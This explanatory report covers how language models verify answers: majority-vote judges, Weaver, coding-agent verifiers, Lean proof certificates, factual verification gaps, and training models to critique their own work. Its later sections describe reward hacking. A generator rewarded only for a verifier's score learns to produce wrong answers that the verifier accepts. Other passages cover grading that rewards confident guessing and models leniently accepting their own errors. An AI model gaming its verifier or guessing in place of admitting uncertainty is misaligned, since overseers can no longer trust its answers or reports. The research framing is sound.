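Taking a majority vote among several verifiers can reduce false acceptances. If three verifiers each accept 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, the majority vote accepts 97% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. This raises the precision ceiling in the first example from 66% to 80%.

In practice, language models used as judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight models instructed to judge answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer. Asking more judges about those answers mostly repeats the error.

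Extra judges lower the precision ceiling when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. If f₁ and t₁ are the acceptance rates with one judge and fₖ and tₖ those for a majority of k judges, the ceiling falls when

fₖ/f₁ > tₖ/t₁

In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers are plausible enough that three-quarters of judges accept them, while only 5% of judges accept the other 40%. A single judge then accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote among very many judges accepts all the plausible ones, which make up 60% of wrong answers. If all judges accept the same 90% of correct answers and reject the rest, voting makes no difference to correct answers. With a solve rate of 40%, replacing a single judge with the majority vote then lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

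The measured effect on MATH-500 was smaller. Going from one judge to a majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The rate for wrong answers rose more in relative terms, and the ceiling fell for 61% of the problems. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the extra calls brought little benefit.

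On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra calls did help. They cut acceptance of wrong answers by about a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Accuracy improved by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and 4.8 with 64. A developer can't tell in advance whether extra calls will help and has to measure it on questions with known answers. Iyengar's planning method does this with a small labeled sample. In every setting tested, one of its versions came within 0.8 points of the best allocation of computing between candidates and checks.

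### Combining weak verifiers

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about using many verifiers. Their system, Weaver, combines up to 33 open-weight judges and scoring models, but gives more weight to the accurate ones and discards the worst.

To set the weights, Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree and the overall share of correct answers. It assumes that verifiers err independently among answers that are all correct or all incorrect. Two verifiers can then agree more often than chance only because both verdicts depend on whether the answer is right, so their agreement rates can be used to estimate their accuracy. Labels for about 1% of the questions are enough to estimate the share of correct answers.

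The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four sets on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Way of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Simple average of ten leading scoring models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote among the 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 91.9% |

The simple average of ten models did barely better than taking the first answer, so Weaver's gain comes from how it selects and weights verifiers, not just from having many. This doesn't refute Stroebl and colleagues, because their limit depends on the false acceptance rate and Weaver is a way to reduce that rate. Running all the verifiers takes a lot of computing, but a small model that the researchers trained to imitate Weaver's combined scores kept more than 98% of the accuracy.

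The assumption that verifiers err independently is the weak point, because Iyengar found shared errors in the verdicts in Weaver's published data. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also saw gains shrink as they added verifiers, which they attribute partly to biases the verifiers share on hard questions. Weaver had difficulty finding the right answer to very hard mathematics problems, where few of the candidates were correct.

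Iyengar's test of Weaver's published scores gave mixed results too. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it was correct only about 43% of the time, less than the 46% to 49% from a single call to one judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, but that isn't directly comparable with Iyengar's 43%, because Iyengar used a different selection of questions and an earlier Llama model.

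### A coding agent with a separate verifier

R2E-Gym, a research system for fixing software bugs, shows how much the acceptance threshold matters. A coding agent with 32 billion parameters reads a bug report, explores the code and writes a patch. A separate language model then estimates the probability that the patch is right, without running it. Iyengar analyzed 22 recorded attempts at each of 492 bugs.

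With one attempt per bug, the agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs. This fell to 25.1% when the system accepted only patches with an estimated probability of being correct of at least 50%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

With at least two attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every fixed threshold. But that comparison counts only how many bugs the system fixed. A system that always submits its highest-scoring patch does so even when that score is low, so a team may still prefer a threshold if a bad patch would do serious harm.

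The verifier also accepted patches for easy bugs more readily than patches for hard ones. It therefore looked better when Iyengar mixed patches for different bugs than when all the patches were for the same bug. A system choosing a patch has to compare candidates for the same bug, so an accuracy figure for all bugs together can overstate how well a verifier selects.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a nearly ideal verifier because its false acceptance rate is near zero. With f = 0, the precision ceiling is 100% for any problem the generator can solve at all, and success equals coverage if the checker accepts every correct proof. A generator that finds a proof on 5% of attempts would succeed 99.4% of the time if given 100 attempts. With the fallible verifier in the earlier example, the same generator's success rate could never exceed 19%.

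The most widely used checker in recent AI work is Lean, a programming language in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small core program checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a step fails, Lean reports where, so the generator can repair that step instead of starting again. A reader still has to look for extra assumptions and for "sorry", a word that lets an author leave a gap in a proof.

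In 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs of results that mathematicians had sought for decades. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* that up to 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote a formal proof. In October, OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture behind many claims that certain computing problems can't be solved quickly.

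A Lean certificate can let a reader accept a result without reading its proof. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture says that any two corners of a flat-sided shape, in any number of dimensions, are joined by a path along its edges, and that the number of edges needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Gil Kalai (2026) recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle it. OpenAI released an AI disproof on November 24, 2026. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts says she hasn't looked at the proof but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate.

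That inference is reasonable from a formal check but would be a poor one from a polished paper. As of October 7, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers by an unreleased OpenAI model and marks the groups of results that have Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that some of the others "could have issues", so readers still have to judge those papers with fallible verifiers.

### What Lean leaves to people

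Lean certifies that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but people still have to decide whether that theorem matches what its author meant. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, whose Lean file is public.

A formal statement can differ widely from the problem it is meant to capture. *New Member* (Washburn, July 2025), a post on a forum for Lean users, presented a formal proof of "Yang–Mills existence and mass gap", another famous open problem, with no extra axioms and no "sorry". The proof relied on four constants from Washburn's own framework, and the theorem used a condition named "is_pure_su3_ym". Lean can check what follows from such a condition but not whether it describes the Yang–Mills theory that physicists mean. The mass gap problem was still open in late November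 2026.

Writing the right definitions is a substantial task in physics. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) used Lean to construct the four-dimensional free bosonic field, a simple quantum field theory in which particles don't interact. They also proved that it satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, a published list of properties such a theory should have. A physicist can compare the axioms in the Lean file with the published list, which is far less work than following the whole proof.

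On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem. It establishes that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts then examined the work. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but said that it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it rests on, which the proof checker, Lean, can't check.

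The choice of statement matters most when a model writes both the theorem and the proof. A search over many candidates may then find a misstated theorem that is easier to prove than the intended one. If that counts as a wrong answer, the false acceptance rate is no longer near zero, and more attempts can again make the results worse. People can prevent this by settling the formal statement before the search starts.

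A statement can be correct and have a correct proof without anyone understanding it. Huiberts works out what the Hirsch result means for the simplex method, a standard algorithm that moves from corner to corner of such a shape. In its textbook form, the method can't always finish in polynomial time. She considers the practical relevance limited because real software departs from the textbook form. She had already helped show that one common departure makes the method run in polynomial time. A reader who had only the certificate would know that the conjecture is false, but not that this matters little for real software. Kalai reports that the mathematician Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the new results.

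STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video of an author explaining the work.

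## When a model checks answers better than it produces them

Most pipelines can't use a proof checker such as Lean, so they use a language model as the verifier. Often it is the same model that generated the answer, called again with a different instruction. Both calls then use the same parameters, so it isn't obvious why the second should catch an error made in the first.

The verification call's input includes a candidate answer, so the model has to judge one answer instead of finding one among all possible answers. How much this helps depends on the task. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish computational, factual and aesthetic versions of the generation-verification gap.

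### Computational, factual and aesthetic gaps

Sudoku has a computational gap between solving and checking. Solving a puzzle may mean trying many combinations of numbers, while checking a finished grid only means looking for repeats in each row, column and box. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker also has a slow solver, because they can propose grids and test them until one passes. The gap is the amount of computation this search takes.

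The P versus NP question is whether a clever method can always avoid the search. Davidson and colleagues write that solving is "provably harder" than checking for many problems, but nobody has proved this for problems like sudoku. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96% on November 24, 2026.

Some experiments show that language models can check answers better than they produce them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models learned to recognize Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start) without being able to produce them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged each step of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and their verdicts agreed with human graders more often than their steps were correct. A model that approved every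 step would agree with the graders exactly as often as its steps were correct, so these models must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

A check that is easy in theory can still be too hard for a particular model. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 288 four-by-four sudokus. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and keeping only the solutions that the model itself rated highly raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. The Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing from this filtering.

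The complexity argument doesn't apply to factual questions. A sudoku contains everything needed to check a finished grid, but nothing in the question "How many moons does Saturn have?" shows whether 274 is correct. The checker has to get the fact from its parameters or from a document.

A factual gap must therefore have another cause. Davidson and colleagues compare it to human memory, since people can often pick a name from a list when they can't recall it. A language model also chooses between just two words when it checks an answer, while producing one may take several tokens, each chosen from the whole vocabulary. A fact the model has learned only weakly may be enough to settle a yes-or-no question but not to produce a name.

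The aesthetic gap is between recognizing quality and producing it. Many people who admire Shakespeare couldn't write like him, and models can prefer a stronger model's text to their own without being able to match it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* adds that creative work is especially hard to produce because it has to be both good and new. Since the judge's standard is only approximate, choosing the highest-rated draft raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee it.

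### Scoring a verifier that could always say yes

Davidson and colleagues define generation utility as the average probability that a model gives the right answer. Verification is harder to score, because a user may propose either a right or a wrong answer. If α is the share of proposals that are wrong, then

verification utility = (1 − α) × P(accepts a right answer) + α × P(rejects a plausible wrong answer)

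A verifier that accepts every proposal would score 90% if one proposal in ten were wrong. The corrected version therefore subtracts the score for always giving whichever verdict is correct more often, which is the larger of α and 1 − α.

GPT 5.4, for example, accepted 80% of correct scores for basketball games played in 2013 and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If half the proposals are wrong, its utility is 84%, which is 34 points better than accepting every proposal. If only a tenth are wrong, its utility is 81%, which is 9 points worse than accepting every proposal. A useful verifier can therefore become harmful when the generator is more accurate.

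The wrong answers also have to be plausible. A model that rejects "The capital of France is Banana" may still accept "The capital of France is London".

### Teaching models invented facts

Researchers rarely know how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues used 150 invented facts, each stated in ten differently worded sentences. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open-weight models on these sentences, two each from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families. The smaller model in each family had 3 to 4 billion parameters and the larger had 11 to 14 billion.

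The training text contained only statements. In the tests, the models had to name the cure, accept the right drug and reject a wrong one. The researchers also asked whether Hoibalbali cures real diseases such as malaria, to check that the models weren't approving the new name for every disease.

| Phase | Training text | Producing the answer | Checking an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | The invented facts | Appears later | Appears first |
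| Further training | About 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts | Drops sharply | Declines slowly, then levels off |
| Updating | The same facts with new answers | Switches to the new answer | Accepts both the new and the old answer |

During the learning phase, models went through a period when they checked facts with well above chance accuracy but could hardly ever produce them. More training usually closed the gap, though the small Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, kept falling, so a developer couldn't have used it to spot this period. In the second phase, larger models retained more of their ability to check, as did models that had trained longer on the facts beforehand.

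Davidson and colleagues call the result of the update a "multi-verse" state. It arises because the new sentences gave the new answer without saying that the old one was false. News reports often do the same. A model trained first on articles saying Saturn has 274 moons and later on articles saying it has 293 could answer 293 and still approve a draft that says 274. A verifier that relies only on its training is therefore a poor safeguard against outdated claims.

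### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested whether large commercial models behave the same way by asking six models from Google and OpenAI about closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The press covers the index heavily, basketball less and old lottery numbers hardly at all. For the least-covered facts, models could neither produce nor check the answer. With more coverage they could check it, and with still more they could do both. They became able to do both earliest for index values and never fully managed it for lottery numbers.

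On the 2013 basketball games, which fall in the middle, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time. Suppose Alice proposes the right score, Bob proposes a wrong one, and the model judges each separately. It accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4% of the time, both 10% of the time, and neither the rest of the time. When it accepts just one score, that score is right about 97% of the time. These figures assume that the two verdicts are independent and that Bob's error is like those in the test, which changed scores by 1 to 10 points.

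The averages over all topics and years are easier to misread because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no checks right but almost never produces a correct basketball score. The last column below removes this advantage by rescaling checking accuracy so that a coin flip counts as 0% and perfect checking as 100%.

| Model | Produces the right answer | Checks correctly, even mix | Checks correctly, rescaled |
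|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

After rescaling, the average gap nearly disappears. These averages are about what one would expect if each model could both produce and check some facts and had to guess on the rest. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest raw gap, 39 points, even though it checks less accurately than chance. But the gap is real for some facts, such as scores from the 2013 games, where GPT 5.4's checking accuracy of 84% rescales to 68%, well above the 50% of scores it could produce.

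Davidson and colleagues found traces of the multi-verse state in a fourth test, on the weekly Billboard chart. Models rejected a random top-ten song more easily than one that held the same rank a week earlier or later. More reasoning didn't help GPT 5.4 much. It accepted 90% of right answers, up from 82%, but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones.

Models also abstained less often when checking answers than when producing them. Several often declined to produce old lottery numbers, but none declined to judge a proposed answer. A pipeline that relies on such a verifier can give an answer where the generator would have abstained.

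### Why other studies found no gap, or the opposite

Two years earlier, Song and colleagues had found almost no gap on factual questions. They define the gap as the accuracy a model gains by filtering its own answers. For each of 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, they had each model generate 128 answers and judge every one. The largest Qwen-2 model was right 41.5% of the time, and filtering added at most 0.3 percentage points. The gain was below one point at every model size. They suggest that checking adds little because a fact either was in the model's training data or wasn't.

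Davidson and colleagues explain the difference between the two results by how much exposure the models had to the facts in training. Natural Questions come from real Google searches, so the models may have seen many of the facts often enough to produce answers about as well as they check them. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, since the best model still got most of the questions wrong.

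The two studies also measure different things. Davidson and colleagues supply the candidate answers, so a fact that a model recognizes but never produces counts toward the gap. Such a fact adds nothing in Song and colleagues' test, because filtering a model's own answers helps only if at least one of them is right. The wrong answers differ too. A model's own mistake is an answer it already found likely, so it is probably harder to reject than a randomly altered basketball score. A factual gap should therefore be most useful when the candidates come from elsewhere, such as a search engine, a user or another model.

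Other studies find a gap in the opposite direction. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports that models can produce impressive text and images without a matching ability to understand them, though the results varied by task. Davidson and colleagues respond that these tasks differ from factual recall, but they do not explain why the gap reverses.

Checking can also require generation. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging a given answer from listing all acceptable answers, which a model has to produce from scratch. A verifier that first writes its own criteria can omit a valid answer and then reject it. The paper also cites a study in which models were better at writing software test assertions than at recognizing which assertions were correct.

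### Checking by the same model, its relatives and other families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 open-weight models as solvers and verifiers on nine benchmarks, from sudoku and mathematics to general knowledge. They measured

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

where precision is the precision ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the earlier example, with a solve rate of 30% and a ceiling of 66%, the verifier gain is 36 points.

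Verifier gain can overstate how much drawing more candidates improves accuracy. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, and a verifier accepts all the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are right, so the verifier gain is 17 points. But drawing more candidates can't raise accuracy, because the model never produces a right answer to the other half of the questions. Verifier gain still predicted real improvements fairly well when Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per question.

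Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking answers by models in other families. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers the more closely their own solutions resembled the solver's. Gains were larger for mathematics and logic than for questions that depend on knowledge, which fits the difference between computational and factual gaps.

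Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while answering. They searched the models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "mistake". At least one appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The search does not show whether the models caught any errors. If the strongest models do check themselves while answering, that would also explain why Song and colleagues, who tested older models not trained to do so, saw self-checking improve with scale on mathematics.

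Checking answers from other families may help more partly because weaker solvers have more room to improve. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that is right 30% of the time can gain up to 70. When a strong model checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker than it is. The family labels are also imperfect. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its R1 model, so some pairs that count as different families share an origin.

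### Independent errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured how lenient models are toward their own errors. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for how lenient each verifier was in general and how convincing each generator's errors were.

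All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At these ratios, a verifier that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

When the models checked only their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. After five rounds in which the model revised its answers using its own verdicts, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and still accepted.

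Hiding the draft helped with biographies in Dhuliawala and colleagues' tests, but it wasn't enough in Jin and colleagues' tests. When the models solved the problem again without seeing the wrong answer, they repeated it or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases, apparently misreading the image the same way each time.

Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, worked better by asking a narrower question. The model first answers again without seeing the candidate answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a neutral question about the visible feature that would distinguish them, such as which side of the body a lesion is on. The model then answers that question in a fresh call, without seeing either earlier answer, and the system keeps the candidate only if the observation supports it. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best other method that hides the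 candidate. All the calls used the same model, so even without a second model, a developer can make a check more independent by changing what it examines.

A second model can also find errors that the first misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than from combining two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude, so the second model also has to be a capable reviewer.

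Using another company's model doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong stock price 3.0% of the time, more than three times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. A document is a more independent source for facts like these. A current list of moons would show that 274 is wrong even if every model has learned that number.

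A verifier lets fewer wrong answers through when it is skilled and when its errors are independent of the generator's, but general benchmarks mostly measure skill. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a verifier can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. Developers should therefore test a verifier on its generator's actual mistakes.

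A verifier that does better on a benchmark can be the worse choice for a particular generator. Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time. On a benchmark of assorted errors, verifier A accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while verifier B accepts 85% and 20%. At those rates, A's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) would be 80%, and B's would be 65%. But if A is closely related to the generator and accepts 40% of its wrong answers, A's precision falls to 50%. If B's error rates stay the same, B is the better choice.

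## Single models trained to check their own work

A developer can also use a verifier's verdicts to adjust the generator's parameters during training, and then leave the verifier out. The trained model works alone, so the system is still end-to-end. It proposes an answer, checks it and corrects it within one long piece of written reasoning.

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten attempts, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, goes through the word letter by letter and reliably gets 1. Writing out the letters helps because models receive the word in chunks ("D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K") rather than as single letters.

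A pipeline has to run its verifier on every question, but a model trained to check its own work needs the verifier only during training. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, argue that editing answers after the model has written them causes delays too long for real products. A model that checks as it writes can also fix a mistake before building on it. If this checking carries over to new kinds of questions, the model can check its answers even where the developer has no verifier.

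### From a verdict to a better model

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs earning a reward become more likely. When a verifier supplies the reward, one common version works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. The verifier scores each one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score.
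4. It changes the parameters so that the tokens in above-average solutions become more probable and those in below-average solutions less probable.

If one of four solutions to the kennel dog food problem, whose answer is 147 kilograms, is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the right solution +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If the right solution contains the line "wait, there are three shepherds", training makes that line more probable along with the rest of the solution. Over many problems, the model can come to check its work regularly simply because checking tends to precede right answers. This may be how recent models came to use the phrases that Lu and colleagues counted, such as "let me check". If all four solutions are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

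A verifier that looks only at the final answer gives an outcome reward. Outcome rewards are easy to compute, since a program can compare two numbers, and they work well. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit them in *DeepSeekMath-V2* with raising models from poor to near-perfect scores on some mathematics competitions within a year. But a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Suppose a model writes that the three shepherds eat 16 kilograms a day and the two bulldogs 5. The correct figures are 15 and 6, but the total is still 21 a day and 147 a week. The solution earns the full reward, and training makes both errors more likely. Outcome rewards also don't work for proofs, which have no final number to compare.

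Step-level rewards avoid this by judging each step. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used human judgments of individual steps to train models for mathematics. Such a judge would reject the 16 and the 5. It would also give credit for the good steps in a solution that goes wrong only at the end, whereas an outcome reward counts every step as a failure. The drawback is the human labor. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe such supervision as expensive in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Two projects from 2025 got detailed feedback mainly from trained models instead.

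### Feedback on individual claims

Xie and colleagues trained FENCE, a verifier that judges one claim at a time and writes a short critique explaining its verdict. They started from Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and used public collections of claims that people had already judged. A larger model wrote the training critiques, and the researchers kept only those whose verdicts matched the human ones. Across ten fact-checking tests on which guessing would score 50%, FENCE averaged 74.7%, compared with 66.4% for Llama 3 8B without this training and 75.3% for GPT-4.

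The researchers then used FENCE to prepare training data for a generator. The generator wrote several biographies of each person, and FENCE checked every claim against documents from a search engine, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph. When a claim failed, the system asked the generator, without showing it any documents, whether the claim was factual. If the generator answered "unknown", the system deleted the claim. Otherwise the generator corrected it using FENCE's critique. Deleting these claims matters because training a model to state facts it has barely learned may teach it to state other things it hasn't learned. FENCE then scored all the original and revised biographies, and the researchers trained the generator on pairs of them to prefer the higher-scoring one.

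| Llama 3 8B as generator | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8 | 17.2 | 51.0% |
| Best earlier training method, generator judges itself | 18.8 | 13.3 | 58.5% |
| The same method, FENCE as judge | 20.1 | 12.9 | 60.9% |
| Full method of Xie and colleagues | 20.4 | 10.8 | 65.4% |

The trained model wrote these biographies from memory, without search or a verifier. It made over a third fewer false claims than before training and slightly more true ones, so it didn't improve just by writing less. However, it declined more often when asked about little-known people. The second and third rows suggest that an outside judge's verdicts make better training data than the generator's own, as expected given that models judge their own errors leniently.

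About a third of the claims were still wrong, though, and readers of the biographies can't tell which ones. FENCE's critiques went into the training data and don't accompany the finished text. A pipeline using the same verifier could have shown readers a critique of every claim.

### Checking the critic

Shao and colleagues wanted a model that could find the flaws in its own proofs. They first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier lists a proof's flaws and gives a score, and its reward is

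1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

This reward doesn't depend on the verifier's list of flaws, so a verifier that scores a bad proof 0 gets the full reward even if the flaws it lists don't exist. A person who relied on the list would then look for the error in the wrong place.

The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws the verifier lists are real and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the researchers used the meta-verifier both to train the verifier and to measure its improvement, so part of the rise may come from criticisms that the meta-verifier rates too highly.

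Next they trained the generator to write a proof followed by a criticism and score of its own work. Without this training, a generator asked to do both tended to declare its proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of the criticism

where the proof score comes from the verifier and the quality from meta-verification. The table gives the most that each combination can earn:

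| Proof | Verifier's score | Model's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal error | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model always earns a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding it, and a still higher one for fixing it, so its best strategy is to look for flaws and fix them before finishing.

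As the generator improved, its flaws became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used meta-verification to confirm the flaws it reported. A proof got a low score if enough of the reported flaws were confirmed, and a score of 1 if no run found a real flaw. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. They report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

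Human experts graded the final model's competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. It also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepSeek's own set of 91 problems, but that is weaker evidence because the verifier that had supplied the training rewards also graded those proofs.

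The competition results come from a generate-then-verify pipeline in which the same model wrote, checked and revised the proofs. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and had the model analyze each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. The results therefore support training a model to check proofs at least as much as they support answering in one pass. In a single attempt of up to 128,000 tokens, the model often recognized that a hard proof was invalid but had no room left to repair it.

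When the model failed to solve a competition problem fully, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof, which is valuable to an overseer.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Most tests don't reward a model for admitting uncertainty, because they score "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A model that is 10% sure of someone's birthday would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, declining is never the best response, however unlikely the model is to be right. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

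Developers encourage guessing if they use the same kind of grading as a reward or choose training methods by test scores. Models may be able to tell when their answers are likely to be right. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning, but less well afterwards. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

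Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For a target of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. This is the same rule that Watson's buzzer used, with the penalty set so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above the target. Because the target is stated in the question, one model can require more confidence to answer a question about a drug dose than a quiz question. Kalai and colleagues want these targets added to established tests, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while the main rankings still reward guessing.

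Whether training could ever eliminate hallucinations depends partly on whether abstentions count as hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, which would presumably include "I don't know".

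### When the verifier is the reward

A verifier's error rates depend on the answers it judges, and reinforcement learning changes those answers. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, but always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer. If acceptance gives a reward of 1 and rejection gives 0, answers of that kind average 1, while correct answers average 0.9. Training will therefore favor that kind of wrong answer if the model ever produces one. A generate-then-verify pipeline would also accept such answers, but in training each acceptance makes the model more likely to produce another.

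*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that people also prefer responses that agree with them, so a model trained on human ratings can learn to agree.

Kirchner and colleagues observed the effect directly in GPT-4-family models solving grade-school math problems. They rewarded some generators only for the verifier's score, not for correct answers. Early in the experiment, when the verifiers were small, this training drove the generator's accuracy below 20%.

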